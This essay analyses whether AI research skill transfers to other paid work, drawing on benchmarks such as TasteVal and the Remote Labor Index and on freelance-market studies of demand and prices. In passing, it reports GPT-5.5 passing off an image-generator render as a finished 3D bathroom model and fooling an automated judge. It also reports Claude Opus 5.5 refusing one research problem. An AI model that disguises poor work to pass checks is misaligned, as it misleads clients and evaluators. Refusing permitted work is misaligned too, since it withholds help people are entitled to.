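AI companies may be unable to make a system that excels at AI research excel at other jobs too, even if they want to. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that companies lack the data to practise most jobs. Public code is unusual because it is the work itself, whereas for most jobs the internet contains only advice and commentary about the work. It is hard to learn a job from these without seeing examples of it being done.

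Reed argues that many tasks have no data at all, so inventing ways to learn from far less data wouldn't help automated researchers with them. The researchers could simulate the missing practice, but they would need to tell whether a simulated success was a real one, which is hard even in programming. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. The problem is worse in business, because nobody knows what customers want until customers choose.

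The strongest objection is that an AI that learns on the job as quickly as a bright new employee wouldn't need the data in advance. Reed doubts that researchers sealed in a data centre could develop such a system, because they would have no varied set of real problems to test it on. This is a guess, as Reed admits about parts of the argument, and it may underrate the variety of problems already found inside a large AI company, which has its own lawyers, accountants and support desk.

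The argument also applies less to cognitive services than to Reed's examples, which include winning elections and negotiating with armed groups. Translation takes text and produces text, and many documents are available online in two languages. Copywriting is text too, although the sales figures that show whether it worked are usually private. Customer support falls in between, since records of the conversations exist but belong to the firms that held them. If Reed is right, AI companies would have to get access to such records one industry at a time, and prices would fall service by service instead of all at once.

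### Automating part of the job and all of it

Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish automating parts of the research job from automating all of it. Imitation and automatic scoring favour automating parts, mostly in engineering, while Erdil and Barnett's claim about breadth applies to the whole job. An AI can write training code, monitor experiments and fix crashes without being able to run a project for months, and it might be no use to a law firm.

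Partial automation can already speed up research considerably. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. On clearly defined tasks the pace was 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check that judgement. According to Globaia's summary, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so people were still doing essential work during this speedup. METR had earlier criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it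 was fully automated.

The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose AI does 75% of the work instantly and people do the other 25% at their old speed. Research then goes four times as fast, and making the AI better at its 75% can't speed it up further. Thomas Kwa applied similar reasoning to the surge in Anthropic's code output, arguing that if everything besides coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding helps only up to a point. Anthropic replies, in effect, that the human share keeps shrinking. At 5% the limit is 20 times the original speed, and at zero human labour no longer sets a limit, leaving chips as the constraint.

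Reed's argument applies even to a fully automated research department, which could still lack practice at other jobs. Erdil and Barnett would expect the prices of most office work to have fallen well before research was fully automated. But neither argument rules out an earlier stage in which AI makes research several times faster under human direction while still being mediocre at most of the services clients buy. During that stage, a large acceleration in research could have no visible effect on a broad price index.

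## Whether skill at AI research carries over to other paid work

Premise 3 of the argument is that research skills transfer weakly to other work. If so, an AI company could make its models far better at running experiments while barely improving their ability to translate contracts. The most direct test would be to train a model only on research tasks and then check whether it gets better at writing advertisements. Scores from many models on the same tests are a more common but weaker kind of evidence. They show whether models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

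### The general factor

Psychologists have asked the same question about people for over a century. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability explained this. The pattern is called a general factor, meaning that a single statistical dimension accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests. Psychologists still dispute whether a single ability causes it.

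The usual way to look for a general factor is principal component analysis. Suppose four models take two tests (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Released | Coding | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 2024 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 2026 | 60 | 80 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 60 |

The method looks for the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. Here that is simply coding plus translation, which gives 40, 80, 140 and 140. It then looks for another combination, uncorrelated with that one, that captures as much as possible of what is left. With two tests, that is coding minus translation: 0, 0, −20 and 20. Squaring each model's distance from the average and adding up gives 7,200 for the sums and 800 for the differences, so the first component holds

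7,200 / (7,200 + 800) = 90% of the variance.

One number per model therefore reproduces most of the table. But C and D have the same number, although D is clearly better at programming and C at translation. Someone choosing between them would care mostly about the 10% of the table that the number doesn't reproduce.

Real scores also have a strong general factor. Epoch AI took 15 benchmarks and calculated the rank correlation between each pair, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the result is much better evidence that skill at coding correlates with skill at mathematics than that either correlates with skill at copywriting.

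Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to a larger collection of scores. The first component explained about half the variance, compared with typically 40 to 60% for people, and every test contributed positively to it. Many models had no scores on some of the tests, so Epoch AI estimated them from the scores of the five most similar models, which may make the models look a little more alike than they are.

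Epoch AI's second component was only borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weight to agentic tests, in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task, and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's perceived priorities, since the company had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

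### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

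The deep and contingent worlds produce nearly identical benchmark tables but have very different implications for prices. In a deep world, an AI that gets better at research also gets better at translation and customer support, so a research feedback loop would improve cognitive services as a by-product. In a contingent world, the correlation lasts only as long as companies keep paying to improve other skills alongside research. A company that put all its effort into research during a software-only takeoff would stop doing this, and the correlation would break down just when an observer most needed it. A correlation of 0.73 from ordinary years can't rule this out.

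AI has resembled each world at different times. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, while early language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised systems at one language task after another. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' current heavy spending on training data for particular industries as stronger evidence. The spending isn't conclusive either, because developers could be buying the data and also getting excellent generalisation from it.

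One way to test whether skill at AI research carries over to other work is to give models a test of an unusual skill and see whether general ability predicts their scores. Outsiders can't tell which skills are unusual, however, because they don't know what the models saw in training.

### Models from different years

The correlations also depend heavily on which models are compared. In the invented table, coding and translation have a correlation of 0.8, but only because models A and B are old and bad at both. Of the two 2026 models, the better coder is the worse translator, so the correlation between them is −1. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and a 2019 model does worse than a 2025 model at practically anything, so scores on that benchmark will correlate with scores on almost any other that covers the same years.

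Rankings on different tests match much less closely when the models all come from a single season. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, compares five models from late 2026. GPT-6 Astra comes second of the five on FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, and last on AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style knowledge work. The rank correlation between those two tests is about 0.1, and the correlation between FrontierSWE v2 and AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, is about 0.3. Five models are too few for a precise figure, and other pairs of tests on the page correlate more strongly. Still, on these tests, a model's coding rank was a poor guide to its rank at office work.

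Krakauer tracked the general factor over time using four tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming problems. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from April to September 2024, and 64% among the four models after that. Krakauer attributes this decline to a change in how companies developed models. They once took the same approach, training larger models on more text, but then began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

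The last figure is weak evidence because, as Krakauer acknowledges, four models on four tests are too few to test for significance. The best models were also close to full marks on some of the tests by then, and the remaining differences on those tests can be mostly noise. The effect of release dates is better established. Across 19 models and five tests, the first component explained 90% of the variance, and 77% after Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time. The general factor is therefore weaker than it first appears, but still present. Ilić and Gignac, whom Krakauer cites, found a figure of 66% across 591 models.

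Krakauer goes further and argues that, beneath the general factor, abilities such as knowledge and code trade off against one another. The evidence is that 7 of the 10 correlations between tests turn negative after subtracting the general factor, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction alone would produce an average of about −0.25. When five tests carry equal weight, each model's leftover scores must add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. The two correlations that stayed clearly positive are more informative. They link competition mathematics with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with programming. This suggests that skills come in clusters, which is a weaker claim than that they trade off.

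### The same model on research and on freelance projects

None of these tests closely resembles a day's work in an AI lab or on a freelance platform. Two newer tests come closer, and Claude Opus 5.5 has been evaluated on both.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the part of research taste that consists of designing experiments and learning from the results. They wrote eight research problems and kept them secret so that no model could have trained on them. They also published a similar problem as an example. It supplies about five billion tokens (word fragments) of messy web text in nine languages, and the task is to select the best 500 million for training a small language model.

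The model under test proposes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent writes the program, runs it on a single chip and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed. Every participant uses the same coding agent, so a model can't do well just by being a better programmer.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many of them recently at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to work under the same conditions without AI help in planning or interpretation. At least two attempted each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard. A model's score is a compute multiplier:

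compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed / chip time the model needed to reach the same result

Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) on seven problems, having refused the eighth. Each attempt cost about $282, against $9,123 for a human. Its final results improved on a deliberately simple starting solution by only 14% more than the best human's did. So its advantage was mainly in reaching a good answer sooner, which is what matters when chips are scarce.

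*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) measures how well AI does work closer to what clients buy. It collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork who had already done the work for pay. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some cost more than $10,000. An AI gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the complete product, such as a floor plan, an animated advertisement or a data dashboard.

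Three people then compare the AI's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Anthropic reports a rate of 21.3% for Opus 5.5.

The two scores are on different scales, so they don't show that Opus 5.5 is more than twice as good as an expert at research and a fifth as good as a freelancer at everything else. TasteVal's multiplier is a ratio of chip time, and a near miss still earns a respectable score. The automation rate counts only projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, so an AI whose work was slightly worse on every project would score zero. TasteVal also removes the programming and reports a clear score after each trial, while a freelance project includes every step and the AI has to judge its own work, such as whether a logo looks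 right.

The Remote Labor Index is also an imperfect sample of cognitive services. Mazeika and colleagues left out teamwork, back-end programming and work that requires talking to the client, which would rule out most customer support. They included a lot of design, audio, video and architecture because earlier tests had concentrated on software, research and writing, where models already did fairly well. Models could therefore have a low automation rate on the index and still be excellent at translation. In the first round of testing in 2025, the few successes were mainly in audio, images, writing and data collection.

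### How the scores rise together

The models' rankings on the two tests are easier to compare than their scores. Several models have scores on both tests. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, published the freelance scores for the middle of the range in its July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Model | TasteVal compute multiplier | Remote Labor Index |
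|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 21.3% |

The eight models rank in almost the same order on the two tests, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Both scores grew about eightfold from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, though the match is partly coincidence because the tests use such different scales. These results are evidence against the view that research skill will improve rapidly while market skills stand still.

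The table has the same weakness as the correlations above, because the models were released over more than a year. Among the three newest, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 swap places, and the gaps between them are too small to mean much. The freelance scores also come from different set-ups. For the July 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety gave models more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would. Some of the later improvement is due to that set-up.

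Even so, the best automation rate on the index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than twice the score of Fable 5.1. Progress would probably be much slower if an AI company were neglecting ordinary work to concentrate on research.

The rise shows that market skills are improving, but not why. Companies may be getting these skills as a by-product of building better research agents, or they may be training for them separately because customers pay for them. Anthropic's product page hints at separate training, since it advertises Fable 5.2 for designing 3D objects, hardware and animations, which are well represented in the index. The model's score on a test of reading charts also rose from 44.8% to 73.4%. If Anthropic trained specifically for visual work, the jump in freelance projects would be consistent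 with a contingent world.

The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate on freelance projects stayed flat, or rose slightly, as the time a human would need increased. AI could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game. If lack of coherence over long projects were what held AI back, it should have failed more often on the longer ones. Erdil and Barnett expect an AI researcher to be useful in almost any office because research requires that coherence, but learning to run a six-month research project wouldn't obviously teach an AI to transcribe music.

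Other failures look more like something research practice could fix. Mazeika and colleagues found that many 2025 agents couldn't check their own work, and delivered corrupted files or a house that changed shape from one view to the next. A good researcher also has to notice when a result is wrong, but checking a design takes skills that checking an experiment doesn't. In the 2026 round, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a renovated bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while the actual 3D model was crude and malformed. A human judge could see this by opening the 3D file. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. The lack of a reliable automated score makes visual freelance work harder to train on than research engineering, which computers can often score reliably.

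Jaffe and Sherburn also compared each model's multiplier in TasteVal with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale of general ability. The two are strongly related, but the slope changed abruptly with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The multiplier had doubled with every 15.7 points of general ability before then, and has doubled with every 4.6 since. Perhaps models passed a threshold beyond which general ability became much more useful for research, or perhaps companies began to train research skills directly. Jaffe and Sherburn think companies may not have started to do so, in which case general progress is improving research skill too. It would still be unclear whether progress in research carries over to other work.

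### Several skills inside research

A test that Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests that research skill is several skills, rather than one that either transfers or doesn't. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell a good research proposal from a poor one. TasteVal, a separate project with a similar name, gives the model a problem and measures how well it experiments. *TASTE* comes closer to testing whether a model can judge which problems deserve an experiment.

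The test has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same winner 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, picked it 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

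Claude Opus 5 was among the models that scored near 50% at choosing between proposals, which is little better than chance. Yet on TasteVal it scored 1.29, planning experiments roughly as well as the best human experts. If skill carries over so poorly from one part of a researcher's job to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over automatically to copywriting.

The contrast is somewhat less sharp than it looks, because TASTE measures agreement with people, while TasteVal measures results. Baig and colleagues found that before filtering and discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* questioned comparing the models with the researchers, who could discuss and revise their answers while the models could not. The reply confirmed this difference but defended varying the models' reasoning effort as a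 more principled way to test them. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Some of the models' errors look like biases that developers could correct. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question at the top of the page, which the researchers had been told not to do. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% by thinking for longer.

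TasteVal's results also show that the models are better at some parts of research than others. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The strongest human experts repeated experiments to see how much results varied by chance, which Fable 5.1 rarely did. Another AI classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found many new combinations of known methods but no newly invented components. It found none in the human experts' submissions either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for invention.

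## How an AI ability moves the price of a service

Pass-through is how much a gain in AI ability changes the market price of human work. It can be large or close to zero, and for some kinds of work a better AI raises the price. It depends on whether clients try the AI, how much it costs them to check its work, and what freelancers do when they lose some orders. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 matches a paid freelancer on about 41% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but freelancers won't necessarily charge 41% less.

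### From a client's trial to a freelancer's rate

A client who has always hired a designer to make brochures might now try AI first. Someone has to check what the AI produces, which may take longer than producing it. If the brochure is good enough, the client keeps it and hires nobody; otherwise, the client hires the designer, having lost a little time and money.

Suppose the designer charges $400, an AI attempt costs $10 and checking it costs $30. (These prices are invented.) If the client accepts a share *a* of the AI's attempts, trying AI first costs on average

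$10 + $30 + (1 − a) × $400.

At an acceptance rate of 21%, roughly Claude Opus 5.5's score on the index, the client's expected cost is $356, and at 41% it is $276. At 2.5%, the best score in October 2025, it would have been $430, more than going straight to the designer. Trying AI first saves money only when the client accepts more than 10% of attempts, so an AI can improve a lot below that level without affecting prices. The threshold is higher for cheaper work, reaching 20% on a $200 project unless checking also gets cheaper.

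Now suppose that every client tries AI first. At any given price, freelancers get only 1 − a of the work they used to get. How far the price then falls depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which freelancers cut back their work when the price falls by 1%, and the demand elasticity is the percentage by which clients buy more. Assume, purely for illustration, that these are 3 and 1. If *p* is the new price as a multiple of the old one, freelancers offer p³ times as much work as before and clients want (1 − a)/p times as much. The two amounts are equal when

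p = (1 − a)^(1/4).

| AI attempts accepted | Average cost of trying AI first | Change in human price | Change in amount of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | $356 | −6% | −16% |
| 41% | $276 | −12% | −33% |

The amount of human work falls almost three times as much as its price, because these freelancers leave readily when pay drops. If they had few other options, the price would fall much further, by about 30% with a supply elasticity of 0.5 and an acceptance rate of 41%. So freelancers' other options can affect the price more than doubling the AI's success rate. The price also depends on adoption. If only half of the clients tried the AI that succeeds 41% of the time, the price would fall by about 6%, the same as if all of them tried the weaker one.

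The example also leaves out an effect that could make the price drop much smaller. AI makes the average brochure cheaper, so clients may order more brochures, and some of the extra orders will need a designer. If clients respond to the lower average cost, again with an elasticity of 1, the human price falls by only about 3% at an acceptance rate of 21% and 4% at 41%. On these assumptions, roughly doubling the AI's success rate lowers designers' prices by only about one more percentage point. At the higher rate, clients order about 50% more projects, which replaces most of the work that designers lost.

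A client can also use AI as a bargaining tool without trying it. In the example, a designer who wants the client to skip the AI has to charge less than $40/a, which is about $190 at an acceptance rate of 21% and $98 at 41%. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025 and heard about such negotiations. One participant said that clients justified lower offers by saying, "I can do this with AI, too." Another said that freelancers had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people had begun charging $1 to $3. That freelancer blamed inexperienced competitors first, then template websites and AI. Only three of the 30 described price pressure directly, so the interviews show how AI can lower a price but not how often it does.

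### Work that AI makes more valuable

AI raises the price of work that it complements. Two things are complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper or better. For example, a shop that wants a chatbot needs a language model and a developer who can connect it to the shop's orders and refunds. Better models make more shops want a chatbot, and each still needs a developer. Developers can charge more until enough other people learn the job.

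The same AI can replace a beginner and complement an expert. A web developer told Hasan that clients often build 60 to 70% of a software project with AI and then get stuck. These clients no longer pay anyone for the easy part, but they have a new reason to hire a fairly senior developer, because the rest of the project requires one.

AI can raise one measure of a price while lowering another. Suppose a programmer used to charge $50 an hour and took eight hours to finish a project, for a total of $400. With AI, the programmer charges $70 an hour but takes four hours, so the project costs $280. The hourly rate has risen by 40%, while the price of the finished work has fallen by 30%. Anyone interpreting price data would need to know which of the two it records.

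Evidence of higher prices for complementary work is rather thin. Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, examined 1.8 million job posts on Freelancer.com from January 2022 to April 2024. Posts that mentioned generative AI had a median minimum budget 1.42 times that of other posts. But 69% of the AI posts involved IT or software, which tends to pay well anyway. On the platform studied by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, programming jobs paid about 40% more than others. The entire gap could therefore reflect the type of work rather than a premium for AI.

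### The first months after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and economists soon began looking for its effects on freelance platforms. Most used difference-in-differences, measuring how work that AI could do changed after the release and subtracting the change in work that AI seemed unlikely to affect. The AI they studied was much weaker than what clients can use now, so the results are most useful as a record of which parts of the market responded first.

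Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that posts for writing and coding jobs prone to automation fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, relative to posts for jobs that needed more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. The data covered 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. The fall was larger in fields where people searched Google more for ways to use ChatGPT, which suggests that demand depended on public awareness of AI's abilities as well as on the abilities themselves.

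The automation-prone jobs that remained were more complex and paid better, which can make average pay misleading. Suppose clients post ten simple jobs at $100 and ten complex ones at $500, for an average of $300. If AI replaces five of the simple jobs, the average rises to $367, although no job pays more than before. A price index that tracks work of fixed quality would avoid this mistake.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 79,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than freelancers in less affected fields. Image generators had almost the same effect on designers and artists.

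These falls are much smaller than the 21% fall in posts, partly because Hui and colleagues counted jobs that freelancers started, and most freelancers started none in a typical month. Among those who got work, the number of jobs fell by 4.7% and income by 5.1%. Pay per job therefore seems to have barely changed, although the income figure has a wide margin of error. Freelancers with strong records fared no better than the rest and possibly worse. They had charged more per job before AI arrived, and they didn't cut their prices significantly afterwards.

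### Fewer posts, similar budgets

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, offer the most detailed comparison of early changes in demand and price. They sorted more than three million job posts from one platform into 116 skill clusters, using data up to September 2023. They labelled each cluster by what language models could do when ChatGPT came out. In 12 clusters, a non-expert with AI could match an expert's work. In 59, AI could at least halve an expert's time, but a non-expert couldn't do the job even with its help. The remaining 45 served as the comparison group.

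Job posts in the 12 substitutable clusters fell by 24% relative to the comparison group. Demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50%, and demand for writers of "About us" pages fell by 59%. The losses were mainly in jobs lasting up to three weeks. The 59 complementary clusters showed no significant change overall, but demand for machine-learning programming grew by 24% and demand for AI chatbot development nearly tripled. Posts seeking novices in complementary work fell by about 15%.

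Clients could state a budget when they posted a job. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant change in those budgets and concluded that clients wanted less work but would pay the same price for it. But their best estimate is that budgets in the substitutable clusters fell by about 12%, with a margin of error from roughly no change to a fall of more than 20%, so the price may have fallen. A stated budget can also differ from what the client ends up paying. The number of applicants per post rose by about 22%, so a client with an unchanged budget might well have got a lower bid.

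These estimates allow a rough check of the worked example. A 24% fall in posts and a 12% fall in budgets would imply a supply elasticity of about 2, not far from the assumed 3. But the elasticity would be far higher if budgets didn't fall at all, so the data can't establish its value.

Shun Yiu, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans examined millions of records from one freelance platform in a study described by Knowledge at Wharton. According to the summary of their results in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), freelancers responded by bidding on fewer jobs and changing which ones they bid for, and some left the platform. Those who leave reduce competition, which protects the price for those who stay, but those who change fields move the pressure on prices to their new field.

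Using data on every post, bid and payment on a large platform from September 2021 to August 2023, Liu and colleagues found that many freelancers moved into programming. In exposed fields other than programming, posts and bids both fell by about a fifth. In programming, posts fell by nearly as much, but bids fell by only about 8%, because ChatGPT had made it easier for existing freelancers from other fields to write code, and they began to bid on programming jobs. Most of those who switched already had good ratings or earnings.

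Switching to programming seems to have helped freelancers. Those who had relied entirely on exposed fields and didn't switch lost about 21% of their monthly income, while those who switched earned about 12% more per bid. The people who switched probably differed in other ways too, so switching might not have helped the rest as much. But the shift shows that AI can push down the price of coding by letting more people offer it, even if no client uses AI to code.

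### Upwork through March 2026

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork workers, with 2.26 million contracts, from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each job category by how many of its tasks a language model could speed up by at least half. Translation scored highest. The number of contracts in the most exposed category fell by 7.0% after ChatGPT's release, relative to a category that scored zero, and by 9.6% in the last four quarters of the data.

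Siddiq and Zhang also asked what clients look for when they hire. For each quarter, they built a model that uses a worker's self-description, credentials, reputation and posted hourly rate to predict how many contracts the worker will get. They calculated how much each factor contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed category, the importance of the hourly rate rose by 1.1% over the whole period after ChatGPT's release and by 1.8% in the last four quarters. The combined importance of the other three factors fell by 7.8% and 10.1% over the same two periods.

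Price could have come to matter more because clients had started to treat a high rate as a sign of quality. To check this, Siddiq and Zhang compared how many contracts expensive and cheap workers got. Before ChatGPT, the more expensive half of workers got more contracts than the cheaper half. In the most exposed category, this gap narrowed by about 3% after the release, which was not statistically significant, and by about 8% in the last four quarters. So clients moved toward cheaper workers. If AI makes most translators' work about equally good, clients have less reason to pay more for a translator with an impressive CV.

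The evidence for that move is only suggestive. Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among job categories 2,000 times to see how often chance would produce the same results. About 12% of the shuffles gave a late shift in demand between expensive and cheap workers at least as large as the real one. Far fewer also reproduced the shrinking advantage of workers with strong profiles.

If clients are switching to cheaper providers, they pay less even though no provider has cut a rate. A client who replaces a $60-an-hour translator with a $30-an-hour one pays half as much per hour, while both translators' posted rates stay the same. This change would show up in an average of invoices but not in an index of posted rates.

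Siddiq and Zhang report that workers' rates were fairly stable, but this is weak evidence on whether prices fell. They saw each profile only once, in March 2026, and had no record of earlier posted rates, so they used workers' earnings on hourly contracts, which were 39% of the total. One worker's hourly pay typically varied by about $8 over the period, while posted rates varied by about $46 between workers. This shows that expensive workers mostly stayed expensive, which their method requires, but that ranking would also hold if everyone's rate fell together. A fall of 6% or 12%, as in the worked example, is smaller than the $8 variation, which is 20% of a $40 rate.

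The single snapshot also leaves out people who closed their accounts before March 2026, who may well include many of those AI hurt most. The comparison group is a problem too, because the exposure scores come from a 2024 paper that rated graphic design at zero and back-end programming at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. AI now does a good deal of both. If demand for designers and programmers has also fallen, subtracting their losses makes the fall in translation look smaller than it was.

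### Whether quantities move before prices

On the freelance platforms, the amount of work probably fell before its price changed. In the early studies, job posts fell by more than a fifth, while budgets and pay per job changed too little to measure reliably. By 2025 and early 2026, clients in exposed fields seemed to care more about price. This order makes sense because a client who no longer needs a writer doesn't post the job. The writer notices only that there are fewer jobs, and may hesitate to cut a rate that new clients might take as a sign of quality.

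The order can reverse if one buyer sets the rate for many workers. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, says a large agency used to pay $5 per minute of video. When the agency began to translate the subtitles by machine and hire freelancers to correct them, it cut the rate to $1.50, a 70% fall that is far larger than any in the platform data.

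It isn't quite the price of the same work, though, because correcting a translation should take less time than writing one. A translator who got through more than three times as much video per hour would earn more than before, but one who still had to rewrite most lines would earn much less. The agency's customers may have seen a smaller price cut, or none, because agencies can keep some of the saving. So a price index of what translation businesses charge and a survey of what translators earn could show very different changes.

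*From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that such a change can reinforce itself, because freelancers whose work loses market value rely more on AI to survive and put less effort into learning skills in depth. If so, what the remaining translators can offer could gradually decline after the cut in the subtitle rate.

For writing, the evidence of falling demand is much better than the evidence on price. *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, from Creatives Unite, reports studies in which demand for freelance writers fell by up to 30% and the earnings of highly exposed freelancers by up to 14%. But the drop in earnings doesn't show that prices fell, because a writer who gets 14% less work at the old rate loses as much as one who does the same work for 14% less. Hasan's freelancers give prices for logos but not for articles.

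Coding is the service that overlaps most with AI research, and its price is especially hard to track. The large studies with detailed results on programming stop in 2023, before coding agents could finish long tasks. Siddiq and Zhang's data run to 2026, but they treat most programmers as barely affected by AI and report hourly rates only for all fields combined. Teutloff and colleagues found that, among programming jobs, demand was weakest for JavaScript, HTML and CSS, the basic tools of web pages, while demand for machine-learning work grew. If those trends have continued, better AI may be lowering the price of a simple website while raising the price of the freelance work most like AI research.

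## How soon research gains reach the market

AI can affect market prices only once somebody can buy it. Suppose a company automates its research in January and puts the resulting model on sale in April. A translation agency tests the model over the summer and cuts its freelancers' pay the following January, a year after the company automated its research. The pay cut is a useful warning if automated research takes a decade to transform AI, but it comes too late if the transformation takes two months.

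### How fast the loop could run

In their Forethought analysis of the software loop, Eth and Davidson use one number, r, to determine whether the loop speeds up. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. They count a new ability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's output as doubled efficiency would. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

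In their example, a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the problems get harder faster than the workforce grows. If the later doublings instead need 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and about five weeks. The times shrink so quickly that any number of further doublings would fit within eight months of the start. Tripling the papers needed each time corresponds to an r of about 0.6, and multiplying them by 1.5 corresponds to about 1.7.

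The value of r for AI research is unknown. Data on image recognition gave a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise this to between 1 and 4 to allow for new abilities and other gains not reflected in the data. But those gains came while computing power was growing quickly, so for a fixed stock of chips they lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the threshold of 1.

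They suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With an r of 0.7, progress slows and the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but AI software would still become about 30 times better in ten months. With an r of 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the same improvement would take less than eleven weeks.

Training could slow the faster version, since a company can't double its software every five days if each doubling requires training a new model. Eth and Davidson think this is more likely to delay a takeoff than to prevent it. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could make the next run a third as long and still use ten times as much effective computing. But the early runs would still be long, giving outsiders some extra time.

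### Whether chips hold it back

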